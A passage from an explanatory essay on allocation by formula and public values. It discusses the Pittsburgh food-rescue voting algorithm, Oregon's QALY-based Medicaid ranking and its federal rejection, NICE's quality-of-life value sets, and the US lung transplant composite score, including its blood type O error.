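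Under this assumption, errors can reverse a majority. Suppose 100 people rank ten organisations, and 55 put A first and B second, while 45 put B first and A last. A beats B by 55 to 45. If the models swap neighbouring organisations 20% of the time, about 11 of the 55 will wrongly put B ahead of A. Hardly any of the 45 will make the opposite mistake, because A and B are at opposite ends of their rankings. B now wins by 56 to 44. Adding voters would not help, because nearly all the errors go in the same direction. Kahng and colleagues prove that every voting rule that always follows consistent pairwise majorities can fail in this way.

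The Borda count already puts B first on the true rankings, with 845 points to A's 495, and the 11 swaps only change the scores to 856 and 484. Kahng and colleagues prove that when one organisation's average score is far enough ahead of another's, the chance that errors will reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 organisations, there were no reversals with *φ* at 0.3 or below. With more noise there were some, but they quickly became less common as the gap between the scores grew.

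The proof shows that the Borda count is stable, not that it picks the right winner. In the example, it chooses B even though 55 of the 100 people prefer A, and someone who believes in majority rule would call that a mistake unrelated to noise. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that their two results are not directly comparable, because the two kinds of rule measure an organisation's lead differently.

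The Pittsburgh vote was also less protected against model errors than the simulated votes. Kahng and colleagues put the accuracy of its models at about 90%, but their average accuracy on the 50 new comparisons would be only 86% even if everyone had chosen the more accurate of their two models. The proof holds for any accuracy above 50%, but the gap between the scores must be larger when the models are less accurate. Individual errors are also less likely to cancel out with 23 models, three of which have almost half the votes.

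The researchers also had practical reasons for using the Borda count, which is easy to explain. Participants liked that it gave every organisation a score, but three of them found it hard to think of any alternative to compare it with.

### A test on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 donations that the charity had placed over five months in 2018. They compared its choices with the dispatchers' actual choices and with random ones. The algorithm could choose only organisations that accepted the type of food and would be open for at least two hours before 6 pm.

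| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Gini index (0 is equal, 100 is all to one organisation) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations to the less-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median income where the food went | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

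Random choice had a Gini index of 32, so the algorithm spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers did but less evenly than random choice would have. The algorithm also sent the food to somewhat poorer areas over slightly shorter distances. The charity had worried that greater equity would mean longer drives, but these figures suggest it would not have.

The comparison makes the algorithm look better than it is, because a real dispatcher has to find an organisation that will take the food that afternoon. In the simulation, no organisation missed a call or refused a donation because its refrigerator was full. Real results would also depend on which of the 12 suggestions the dispatcher picked. The differences in poverty and income are statistically significant but fairly small, and both measures describe neighbourhoods, not the people who ate the food.

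### What participants said about fairness

In interviews, every participant said that the charity's concern for fairness and its inclusion of several groups made them see the algorithm as fairer and trust it more. Eight came to view the charity more favourably, some because they had experienced how hard the choices were. One volunteer, who had doubted that an algorithm could help with such complex decisions, trusted it "wholeheartedly" after seeing how well the models predicted the answers.

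Another volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which she considered most important. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to make it, but she couldn't tell whether the others had put as much thought into their models as she had.

These answers are encouraging evidence that the system meets the legitimacy test among people who took part. But the interviewers had also built the system, and one donor said he thought it was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. Nobody asked organisations that had not taken part, including those that would have lost donations.

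### What the charity uses now

Lee and colleagues built the tool into the charity's software and planned to try it in daily work next. There is no sign that the vote among models went into lasting use. In 2024 Food Rescue Hero, the software platform used by 412 Food Rescue and its partners in other cities, introduced a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces it to research with Min Kyung Lee, the first author of *WeBuildAI*. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest higher if they are close to the donor or haven't had a donation for a while. A dispatcher still decides. The published description includes no models of individual stakeholders and no vote.

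The tool also leaves out food insecurity, because the available data don't cover every area where the partners work. Its description includes none of the neighbourhood measures of need that the Pittsburgh participants weighed, so the tool now seems to account for need mainly through the time since an organisation's last donation. An organisation in a wealthy suburb would rank equally with one in a poor district if they were the same distance away and had waited equally long.

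In *People Over Algorithms*, written for Food Rescue Hero, Ridge says that the quarter of sites with the fewest rescues have doubled their number of rescues since the tool was introduced. She gives no figures for other sites or for a period without the tool. Sites with unusually few donations in one period would tend to get more in the next even without the tool, so it may account for only part of the increase.

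Ranking agencies by the wrong attributes can also reinforce unequal treatment. Feeding America, a US network of food banks, ranked agencies partly by how responsive they were. Stanford (2026) reports that some agencies still received more than others and that nearly a quarter of the network's unexpected donations went to waste. Similarly, Ridge says that systems in which organisations claim food themselves favour those with staff to spare.

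412 Food Rescue has since adopted other algorithms. Two of them help manage volunteers and do not choose who gets the food. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* describes one, which helps decide when and how to notify volunteers about a delivery. *RescueLens* (2025) presents the other, which uses a language model to sort volunteers' feedback. It was introduced in May 2025 and handled more than 1,200 comments within months.

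### What participation added and what it cost

Five of the 15 participants who saw both the learned model and the rule they had written preferred their rule. In the sessions, people also had time to notice their inconsistencies and a reason to resolve them. An anonymous survey could have collected the same comparisons from more people for less money, but it would normally have kept the learned model for everyone.

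Some employees discovered that they favoured mid-sized organisations while their colleagues favoured large ones. The volunteers' models varied widely, although staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives. One employee concluded that she had probably been hearing mostly from people with complaints. These findings would be useful to the charity even if it never ran the algorithm.

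The four individual sessions took each participant at least four hours, compared with about seven minutes for the second kidney exchange survey. The payments were small, at $10 an hour, but each session also needed a researcher, and about a third of the participants left before the end. *Heterogeneous participation and allocation skews* (2025) argues that allocation systems which rely on participation favour people who can take part, and asks whether the information they gather justifies that advantage. In Pittsburgh, even volunteering required free time and a car, and the clients had no vote.

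Recipient organisations, however, had votes on donations they might receive themselves. Lee and colleagues think strategic answers are unlikely to help, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions, and only indirectly. But an organisation knows its own size and its neighbourhood's poverty rate, and these change slowly, so exaggerating their importance in its model could help it with every donation. With three votes in 100 it would not gain much, and there is no evidence that anyone tried. Lee and colleagues say the question needs testing in real use.

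It is also unclear whether participation improved the distribution of food. The researchers compared their system with dispatchers and with random choice, but not with a simple formula that the staff could have written. Any formula that gives enough weight to the time since the last donation will spread food more evenly, and Suggested Nonprofits does this without modeling any stakeholders.

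## Oregon's ranking of medical treatments: public values in a formula, and why the first list was withdrawn

In Pittsburgh, models of 23 people ranked organisations for one food donation at a time. Around 1990, Oregon used the public's values on a much larger scale, to help rank almost every treatment that the state might buy for its poorest residents. For the first list, a commission built a formula that included those values, then withdrew the list that the formula produced.

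### Covering more people by paying for fewer treatments

The states run Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for poor people, and fund it jointly with the federal government. To qualify in Oregon, most applicants had to belong to a particular group, such as families on welfare, and have an income far below the federal poverty level. The Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, reported in its *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (May 1992) that about 16% of the state's population had no health insurance.

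A 1989 Oregon law promised Medicaid to every legal resident below the poverty level, which was $11,570 a year for a family of three in 1992. The state expected this to add about 120,000 people within five years. To help pay for them, it would stop funding the least important treatments. A Health Services Commission of five doctors, four consumers, a nurse and a social worker would rank the treatments from most to least important. The legislature's budget would then set a cutoff on the list, and Medicaid would cover everything above it. Legislators could move the cutoff but not change the order. If money ran short, they had to find more or cover fewer treatments, and could not remove people from the programme.

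Kitzhaber's *Prioritising health services in an era of limits* describes the aim as better health, and access to care as only a means to it. But the trade-offs were mostly between poor people, since someone already on Medicaid could lose cover for a treatment so that someone else could get insurance.

### The first formula

Groups of doctors and other practitioners drew up about 1,600 pairs of a condition and a treatment, such as appendicitis and the removal of the appendix. For each pair, the commission calculated:

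cost of the treatment / (gain in quality of life × years that the gain lasts).

The denominator of this fraction is measured in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health. A year in health rated 0.7 counts as 0.7 QALYs, and death counts as 0. The formula therefore gives the cost per QALY, and Oregon ranked the treatments with the lowest cost first.

Practitioners estimated how likely a typical patient was to be dead, perfectly healthy or in some state of ill-health five years later, with and without the treatment. Ratings of the quality of each state came from a public survey. In early 1990, interviewers called random telephone numbers and completed 1,001 interviews, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* describes. Respondents scored 23 symptoms and six limitations, such as needing a wheelchair, from 0 ("as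 bad as death") to 100 (good health). They had to imagine each problem was permanent. If someone gave 90 to the best state of health and 72 to having trouble talking, that problem took away 18 points, or 0.18. The weight for each symptom was the average loss across respondents.

The commission estimated that surgery for chronic middle-ear infections cost $1,500 and improved quality of life by 0.241 for 69 years, which comes to 16.6 QALYs at about $90 each.

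An invented comparison shows how a minor treatment can come out ahead of one that saves a life:

| | Dental treatment | Emergency operation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $60 | $6,000 |
| Quality of life without it | 0.9 | 0 (the patient dies) |
| Quality of life with it | 1 | 0.95 |
| Years that the gain lasts | 6 | 40 |
| QALYs gained | 0.6 | 38 |
| Cost per QALY | $100 | $158 |

The dental treatment ranks higher, although the operation gives its patient more than 60 times as much health. This is correct by the formula's standard, because for the price of one operation the state could treat 100 dental patients and gain 60 QALYs, compared with 38 from the operation. Hadorn explains in *Oregon priority setting process* that cost-effectiveness theory supports this kind of ranking because it produces the most health from a fixed budget. The order of the two treatments affects patients only if the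 funding line falls between them.

### The draft of May 1990

The commission's draft list ranked surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, both of which can be fatal, at about the same level as dental caps. DiPrete and Coffman (2007), who worked on the plan for the state, report in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that treatment for badly aligned teeth caused by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately expensive and moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. The list conflicted with the judgement of every commission member, doctors and non-doctors alike, and the commission abandoned the formula.

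### Bad data or a missing value

Some experts blamed the data. The commission had sorted costs into 14 ranges and used the midpoint of each, and many of the forecasts were clinical guesses because few treatments had good outcome studies. For example, the forecast for middle-ear infections was that 15% of untreated patients would die within five years, compared with 1% of those who had surgery. If only 1% of untreated patients died and the other 14% who had been forecast to die were healthy, the gain from surgery would fall from 0.241 to 0.101 and the cost per QALY would rise from $90 to about $215.

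The survey had problems too. More than a third of the respondents (38%) gave at least one answer that contradicted another, for example by scoring a symptom above the best possible health. Oregon had adapted its questions from a survey that researchers carried out face to face in San Diego in the 1970s. Most of the results were similar, but three were very different:

| Problem | Loss of quality, Oregon | Loss of quality, San Diego |
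|---|---|---|
| Bad burn over large areas | 0.372 | 0.367 |
| Stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea | 0.370 | 0.290 |
| Wheelchair or walker under one's own control | 0.373 | 0.060 |
| Bed, or wheelchair controlled by someone else | 0.560 | 0.077 |
| Losing consciousness | 0.114 | 0.407 |

The order of the questions may explain the last three rows. Oregon's interviewers first described a person who was in hospital, used a wheelchair, needed help to eat and lost consciousness. They then removed one problem at a time and recorded how much the score improved. They removed the blackouts first, when the other problems were still so bad that the score improved little. The wheelchair was the last problem left, so people compared it with perfect health. A different order could have produced very different weights from the same people.

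David Hadorn, a doctor who studied the exercise, argued in a 1991 article that better data would not have saved the list. In his view, the formula left out the rule of rescue, people's sense that they must save an identifiable person in mortal danger if they can, even when the money would do more good elsewhere. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* finds the same conviction in English disputes over cancer drugs. In 2005, health officials in Stoke refused to pay for Herceptin for a patient with breast cancer, then reversed their decision after public pressure and questions from the health secretary.

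Hadorn's diagnosis explains the ranking of dental caps better than bad data does, because the dental treatment still comes first in the invented comparison, where the figures contain no errors. DiPrete and Coffman similarly conclude that the formula could measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it.

It is less clear that the public held the missing conviction. Eleven commissioners rejected the draft. When the state held 47 community meetings in 1990, the organisers recorded 13 values that participants expressed, and a duty to rescue people whatever the cost was not among them. Participants agreed unanimously that preventive care was essential, gave cost-effective treatments high priority, and said that a longer life was worth less if its quality was poor. However, these meetings are weak evidence about the public. The Office of Technology Assessment puts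 total attendance at about 1,000, or around 20 people per meeting, and those who chose to come may not have been typical of the state. People may also feel a duty to rescue only when they hear about a particular patient, whereas the meetings discussed types of care.

### Categories and adjustment by hand

For its second attempt, the commission sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories before the individual treatments. Each member rated every category from 1 to 10 for its value to society, its value to a person who might need it, and how essential it was to a basic package of care. Members then compared, discussed and revised their ratings. The top category was treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery, followed by maternity care and then treatments that prevent death without full recovery. Treatments that bring little or no improvement came last.

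Within each category, the commission ranked treatments by their expected gain in quality of life, still using the survey weights. Cost no longer entered the calculation directly. Finally, the members went through the list line by line and moved treatments that seemed misplaced. They published the list of 709 pairs in May 1991, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587.

The Office of Technology Assessment compared the published list with the order that the categories and expected gains alone would have produced, and found that changes by hand had moved nearly a quarter of treatments at least 100 places. Liver transplants for cirrhosis caused by alcohol fell from 263rd to 690th, which took them out of the funded part of the list. Most of the most expensive treatments also moved down by at least 100 places, so cost again influenced the ranking, through the members' judgement. A treatment's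 category largely determined its final position, while the expected gain had rather little influence.

### The federal refusal

Oregon needed federal permission to change its Medicaid programme, but on 3 August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, refused it. The Americans with Disabilities Act had come into effect for public services that year, and his department concluded that Oregon's list rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces the department's analysis.

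The department objected mainly to the telephone survey, which it said "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities". It cited research showing that people who don't have a disability underestimate the quality of life of those who do. Oregon's own report had found that respondents who had experienced a problem rated it less severe than other respondents did. Oregon replied that the survey's effect was real but limited. The department responded that, by the state's own figures, replacing every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 treatments at least 30 places, and one of them 161 places.

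It also objected to two of the values from the public meetings, "quality of life" and "ability to function", which the commission had used when adjusting the list by hand. It could find no medical reason for funding liver transplants for other kinds of cirrhosis but not for cirrhosis caused by alcohol, and alcoholism is a disability under the Act.

The Clinton administration approved a revised plan in March 1993, though NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier?* notes that the administration still had concerns about discrimination and asked for more changes. By then the commission had removed the survey data. According to DiPrete and Coffman, federal officials would accept only two objective factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The commissioners did not think their method had been biased, but agreed in order to extend coverage. Without most outcome measures, they had to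 rely more on their collective judgement, and many of the public's values now reached the list only through that judgement. Dropping the survey data removed a biased measurement, but it also made the values in the ranking harder for an outsider to check.

In 2006, the commission introduced a new formula with weights it chose itself. It gave preventive care a category weight of 95 and treatment to cure or slow a fatal disease a weight of 40. It then multiplied these weights by scores for factors such as suffering, effects on other people and the effectiveness of the treatment. The rule of rescue had much less influence on this list than it may have had on the 1991 list. DiPrete and Coffman still expected almost the same treatments to go unfunded.

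The list saved less money than its designers had hoped. The funded part cost about 90% as much as the whole list would have, and the federal government was reluctant to let Oregon fund fewer treatments when revenue fell. But DiPrete and Coffman count 1.5 million people who had gained coverage by 2007.

### The disability objection and the reply

One of two objections to using public quality weights is that people's answers may rest on factual mistakes. For example, people who have never used a wheelchair may imagine life in one as worse than it is. In that case, the survey might have passed the agreement test, because it recorded what most people thought, but failed the reflection test, because better-informed people would have answered differently. Asking people with experience of each condition would help correct this.

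The other objection would remain even if the weights were accurate. Suppose two treatments each save 35-year-olds who will live another 40 years. Patients recover fully after the first treatment, but after the second they need a wheelchair controlled by someone else. With Oregon's weight, each year counts as 1 for the first group and 0.44 for the second, so the treatments yield 40 and 17.6 QALYs per patient. Saving someone in the second group therefore counts for less than half as much, even though they may want to live just as strongly.

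A defender of QALYs can reply that low values for disability also count in disabled people's favour. A treatment that enabled such a patient to walk again would gain 0.56 QALYs a year with Oregon's weight and only 0.077 with San Diego's. An algorithm that treated life in a wheelchair as equal to full health would assign the treatment no benefit. This is a good reason to measure quality of life when comparing treatments that improve it, but it does not address the complaint of someone who needs life-saving treatment and will remain disabled afterwards.

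One compromise is to count quality of life when a treatment relieves a condition but count all years equally when it saves a life. A treatment that saved lives and prevented disability might then score no better than one that only saved lives. Another compromise is to count years of life without adjusting for quality, as the United Kingdom's liver transplant score does, but this approach gives no credit for relieving pain.

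Oregon's use of QALYs is still disputed. The National Council on Disability, a federal agency, challenged it again in its *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services* (2022), but denied opposing cost-effectiveness analysis in general. In February 2024, Terdal, who had done research for the council, thanked an Oregon House committee for supporting a bill to ban QALYs from the ranking.

### Public values in England's drug decisions

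England routinely uses public valuations of health. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund, and usually measures their benefits in QALYs. Patients describe their own health in a questionnaire called EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. A value set then converts each combination of answers into a number, using values supplied by members of the general public rather than by the patients.

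Researchers usually measure such values with a time trade-off, which asks how many years of life a person would give up to be healthier. If someone considers ten years with severe pain as good as seven years in full health, a year with that pain has a value of 0.7. Five questions with five possible answers each can describe 3,125 health states, so researchers ask about a selection of them and fit a model to predict the values of the rest.

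NICE compares a new treatment's extra cost with its extra QALYs. A drug that costs £12,000 more than existing care and adds half a QALY costs £24,000 per QALY, and a committee considers whether that is below the threshold for what the health service should pay. NICE assesses treatments one at a time, so it never publishes a list with dental caps next to appendicitis. It has still had to accommodate the rule of rescue. In 2009, after the disputes over cancer drugs, it relaxed the threshold for treatments that extend the lives of people close to death. It now has a severity modifier, which gives QALYs more weight when a condition is severe.

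Both the value set and the power to set the threshold have recently changed. In December 2025, NICE (2025) described a new value set, then in development, based on the judgements of 1,200 members of the public. Walker's *New EQ-5D-5L value set for the UK* (2026) reports that it was published in the journal *Value in Health* on 24 March 2026. The new set is for the version of the questionnaire with five levels of answer (5L), and replaces one for an older version with three (3L). After a consultation in April and May, NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the set, according to Lamb's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026). DHSC's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) explains that regulations the government laid before Parliament on 3 March gave ministers a limited power to set the standard threshold. The public's answers help to determine how many QALYs a treatment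 produces, and ministers can decide how much the health service should normally pay for each one.

Lamb, writing for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association, says that under the new values, treatments that extend life will tend to look more cost-effective and those that only improve its quality less so. This would follow if the new set gives higher values to poor health. Suppose the value of living with some illness rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A drug that gives patients two more years with the illness now adds 1.2 QALYs instead of 1. A drug that raises their quality of life to 0.9 for two years, without extending it, adds 0.6 instead of 0.8. The choice between Oregon's wheelchair weight and San Diego's has the same effect. A new value set can therefore benefit patients with one illness at the expense of patients with another.

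The industry association examined 71 past NICE decisions and warned that patients could lose access to some medicines. The association has a commercial interest in the outcome, but NICE also accepted in its consultation that the change could have negative effects, and proposed to limit them by using the flexibility its methods already allow. NICE defended the new set as a more accurate way to estimate benefits, and asked respondents whether the change could lead to unlawful discrimination, including on grounds of disability.

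## Lung transplants in the United States: weights from the transplant community in national use

Since 9 March 2023, the body that distributes donor organs in the United States has ranked everyone waiting for a lung by a composite score. To help set the weights in that score, it asked the transplant community how much each attribute should count. This question was more direct than Oregon's, which asked the public to rate states of health. Oregon later had to remove those ratings from its ranking. More than 3,000 people a year now receive lungs under the composite score, so researchers can compare what its designers expected with what happened to patients.

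### From 36 categories to one score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules for allocating donor lungs, which its committees of transplant specialists and community representatives help draft. When a donor's lungs become available, a computer ranks the candidates, and the first candidate's hospital gets the offer. If that hospital declines, the offer goes to the next candidate's hospital.

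Until 2023, the computer sorted candidates into 36 categories by age, blood type and distance from the donor hospital. Within each category, it ranked everyone aged 12 or over by a lung allocation score from 0 to 100. The score was based on urgency, meaning how long a patient would probably live in the next year without a transplant, and on expected survival in the first year after one, with urgency counting twice as much.

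No patient could rank above anyone in a higher category. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, give an example of two adults with the same blood type as the donor. Candidate A is 200 nautical miles away with a lung allocation score of 50, and Candidate B is 251 nautical miles away with a score of 90. Because the innermost zone ended at 250 nautical miles, A would get the offer even though B was much sicker.

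The new score has no distance zones. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, set out its nine attributes. A candidate's rating on each attribute, from 0 to 100%, decides how many of the maximum points count towards the total:

| Attribute | Maximum points | Who gets the most |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25 | Patients likely to die soonest without a transplant |
| Survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | Patients likely to live longest |
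| Blood type | 5 | Patients whose blood type suits the fewest donors |
| Antibodies | 5 | Patients whose immune systems would attack most donors' tissue |
| Height | 5 | Patients whose height suits the fewest donors |
| Childhood | 20 | Everyone who joined the list before turning 18 |
| Past donation | 5 | Everyone who has been a living organ donor |
| Travel cost | 5 | Patients at the nearest hospitals |
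| Other effects of distance | 5 | Patients at the nearest hospitals |

These maximums don't determine how much each attribute matters in practice, because the ratings follow different curves. If *d* is the number of days that a patient would probably live in the next year without a transplant, then

urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24.

A patient with no time left gets 25 points, one with 30 days gets 19, and one with half a year gets about four. The lung committee reasoned that with each day on the list, a patient with four days left loses a quarter of the remaining chance of an offer, while a patient with 100 days left loses only 1%. Points for survival after a transplant rise in a straight line because the committee thought each day of benefit should count the same.

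Urgency and survival have equal weights, but most patients differ much less in their survival scores. According to Valapour, Masotti and colleagues in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, just over half of the candidates at the end of 2024 were expected to live between 1,360 and 1,485 days in the five years after a transplant. The survival scores of any two of these candidates differ by at most 1.7 points, while a difference in urgency can be worth more than ten times as much. This may be why Valapour and colleagues found no clear tendency for lungs to go to the candidates with the best long-term prospects.

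### Reading weights from the old rules

Before choosing new weights, the committee wanted to know what weights the old rules implied. Revealed preference analysis estimates such weights from choices. Researchers usually apply it to people, but Stewart and colleagues applied it to the computer's own lists. They took 6,466 lists from 2018 for lungs from adult donors, with an average of 402 candidates each, and looked for the formula that best reproduced the order:

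score = 0.040 × lung allocation score − 0.007 × distance in nautical miles,

plus 1.008 if the candidate had the same blood type as the donor, minus 1.008 if not, and minus 1.601 for a child under 12. Children lose points here because the old rules offered adult donors' lungs to older candidates first.

The formula gives A 1.608 points and B 2.851, so it reverses the old order in that example. In most cases its rankings stayed close to those under the old rules, with an average rank correlation of 0.93.

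To compare the attributes, the researchers calculated how many points separated the best and worst values of each. Distance ran from 0 to 4,415 miles, a difference of 30.9 points. The lung allocation score accounted for 3.8 points, blood type for 2.0 and age for 1.6. Distance therefore made up 81% of the total. That percentage depends on the longest distance in the comparison, as the same coefficients show:

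| Longest distance compared | Distance | Lung allocation score | Blood type and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,415 nautical miles | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 27% | 25% |
| 500 | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| 250 | 19% | 42% | 39% |

Alcorn (2020) points out in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* that hospitals might never have accepted lungs from 4,415 miles away. An exchange rate between two attributes avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the range of distances. In this formula, 25 points of lung allocation score are worth 143 miles.

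However, even the exchange rate describes a trade-off that nobody made, because under the old rules distance made no difference between two patients in the same zone and outweighed everything else between patients in different zones. The figure of 143 miles is an average of these two cases. Stewart and colleagues accept that their weights may not match what policy-makers intended. Their formula has the same limitation as a weighted sum fitted to the choices of someone who uses thresholds.

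### Turning ratings into weights

OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty, to find out what people wanted the weights to be. Participants say which of two attributes matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely). Freedman and colleagues had instead asked lay people to choose between two patients.

Take someone who rates urgency as twice as important as survival and four times as important as distance, and survival as twice as important as distance. With three attributes, the calculation multiplies the ratings in each row, takes the cube root and scales the results to add up to 100%:

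| | Against urgency | Against survival | Against distance | Product | Cube root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 57% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 29% |
| Distance | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 14% |

For more attributes, Saaty's method uses matrix algebra, but the idea is the same.

These ratings are consistent, because two times two is four. Another person might also rate urgency as twice as important as survival and survival as twice as important as distance, but then rate distance as twice as important as urgency. The calculation gives this person three equal weights, exactly as if they had called every pair equal. Saaty therefore added a measure of inconsistency. For three attributes, let *q* be the urgency-to-survival rating times the survival-to-distance rating, divided by the urgency-to-distance rating. Then

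*λ* = 1 + ∛*q* + 1/∛*q*, and inconsistency = ((*λ* − 3) / 2) / 0.58,

where 0.58 is roughly the average of (*λ* − 3) / 2 for random ratings. Consistent ratings make *q* 1 and the inconsistency 0. The circular ratings make *q* 8, *λ* 3.5 and the inconsistency 0.43. By convention, anything above 0.1 is a reason to ask the person to think again.

Weights can be imprecise even when the inconsistency value is low. If the first person had rated urgency nine times as important as distance instead of four times, the inconsistency would be only 0.06, but the weights would change to 65%, 25% and 10%. The measure also covers only one sitting, so it doesn't show whether that person would give different but equally consistent ratings a week later.

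### The exercise of 2020

OPTN put the exercise on its website and publicised it through regional meetings, professional societies and patient groups. Alcorn reports that 196 people took part, of whom 44% were professionals at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, a group that included recipients' families. They spent an average of about eight minutes on it. Because hospital staff were the largest group, Alcorn also calculated weights that gave each of six groups equal influence, and those weights are shown below.

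| Attribute | Old rules, fitted | Participants, 2020 | Score of March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival after a transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 5% (blood type only) | 18% | 15% |
| Age | 4% (adults first) | 22% (children first) | 20% (children first) |
| Past donation | none | 11% | 5% |
| Distance and travel | 81% | 10% | 10% |

(The participants' column adds up to 98% because of rounding.)

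Every group wanted survival to count for more relative to urgency than it did in the lung allocation score, which gave urgency a weight of 67 and survival 33. Hospital professionals chose 56 for urgency and 44 for survival. The general public chose 36 for urgency and 64 for survival, nearly reversing the existing policy, but its figure comes from fewer than 50 people because the public was one of several groups that together supplied only a quarter of the participants. The staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors, considered being a past donor the most important attribute, while every other group ranked it last or second to last.

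OPTN didn't intend the exercise as an opinion poll. Its staff told the lung committee in October 2020 that informed answers mattered more than a large sample (OPTN 2020, meeting minutes).

 The minutes also show how hard people found the task. Some patients were distressed because they felt they were "playing God".

The ratings contain no quantities. A person who calls urgency much more important than distance may be thinking of a week of life against 50 miles, or a day against 1,000. Staff converted the results into exchange rates for the committee. Under the old rules, having one day less to live counted as much as being 1.2 nautical miles closer to the donor. It counted as much as 27 miles by the participants' ratings, and 47 by an earlier set of the committee's own ratings. One member found these figures unsettling and said they would have answered differently if the questions had included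 numbers. OPTN's staff had considered asking people to choose between detailed cases, but thought such experiments worked less well with patients.

### How the committee used the answers

The committee treated the participants' ratings as a starting point. It kept the low weight for distance and the roughly equal weights for urgency and survival, but raised the combined share of urgency and survival from 37% in the exercise to half of the total.

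The committee also changed the period over which it measured survival. The exercise had asked about the first year after a transplant, but the committee's chair said that almost all recipients live that long, so the measure hardly distinguishes between candidates. In an informal poll at the October meeting, nine of 14 members put urgency ahead of one-year survival and three did the opposite, but members said they would have answered differently about longer survival. Miller and Alcorn report that the committee switched to five years after an analysis found those forecasts about as reliable as the one-year ones. Participants in the exercise had also asked for a longer period in their comments, though nobody had rated one.

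The committee then compared six sets of weights in a computer simulation of the waiting list. The old rules produced 435 deaths among waiting patients. With 10% of the weight on distance, the new score produced 260 deaths if urgency and survival counted equally, and 231 if urgency counted double. Equal weights therefore led to 29 more deaths on the waiting list than double urgency, but they lowered the share of recipients who died within two years of a transplant from 23.71% to 23.44%, or by about three in every 1,000. Offsetting 29 deaths at that rate would take more than 10,000 transplants, roughly three years' supply. The committee still chose equal weights, which is easier to defend if most of the benefit comes after two years, or if small differences between simulations are partly chance.

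Former living donors received five points despite opposition in the committee. At the October meeting, ten of 15 members wanted to remove these points from the score. Members argued that donating a kidney doesn't cause someone to need a lung, and that other good deeds earn no priority. Many donors had also told OPTN's patient committee that they were uncomfortable about going ahead of sicker people. But OPTN kept the points because it wanted to treat past donors in a similar way for every organ.

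Children had much stronger support, with 13 of 15 members ranking priority for them above urgency. Some did so on the "fair innings" principle that those who have had less life should come first. Others objected that teenagers often do worse after a transplant than older adults, and one struggled to justify putting a 17-year-old ahead of a 19-year-old who might live longer. The final score keeps the cutoff at 18. A patient who joins the list the day before turning 18 gets 20 points, the same number an adult with about 24 days to live gets for urgency, while a patient who joins a day later gets none.

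### The blood type O error

About half of the people on the waiting list have type O blood. As with kidneys, they need a type O donor, but the simulation let them accept lungs from donors of every blood type, so it predicted that they would do better under the new score. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) reports that transplants for type O patients instead fell from 308 in the three months before the change to 276 in the three months after, while transplants rose for every other blood type.

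The table of weights had five points for blood type, but type O patients received only 0.455. The reason seems to be the rating curve. If *p* is the share of donors whose lungs a patient cannot accept, the policy's formula for antibodies is

points = 5 × (100^*p* − 1) / 99.

This scoring works for antibodies, which can rule out 99% of donors and so give a patient 4.8 points. A patient who cannot accept half of the donors gets 0.455 points, the same as the original figure for type O. No blood type rules out enough donors to score close to five points, the maximum that the weights appeared to allow.

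On 27 September 2023, OPTN raised the points for type O to 5, for type B from 0.24 to 2.24 and for type A from 0.05 to 0.30. Type AB patients, who can accept lungs from anyone, still get none. The earlier points reflected a wrong prediction about their effects, not a decision that type O patients should wait longer. More participants or better questions in 2020 wouldn't have prevented the error. OPTN found it by counting transplants after the launch.

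Doctors who think a patient's score is too low can ask a national review board for an exception. OPTN (2024) reports that registrations with such a request rose from 169 to 307 in its one-year comparison, and that monthly requests fell after the September correction. According to Lyden and colleagues, a disproportionate share of exceptions went to type O patients.

Lyden and colleagues compared about 2,800 adults on the list in the six and a half months before the correction with a similar number in the same length of time after it. They adjusted for urgency, expected survival, height, antibodies and hospital. The transplant rate of type O patients rose by 29%, with a margin of error from 13% to 47%. It went from 40% to 52% of the rate that type A patients had before the correction.

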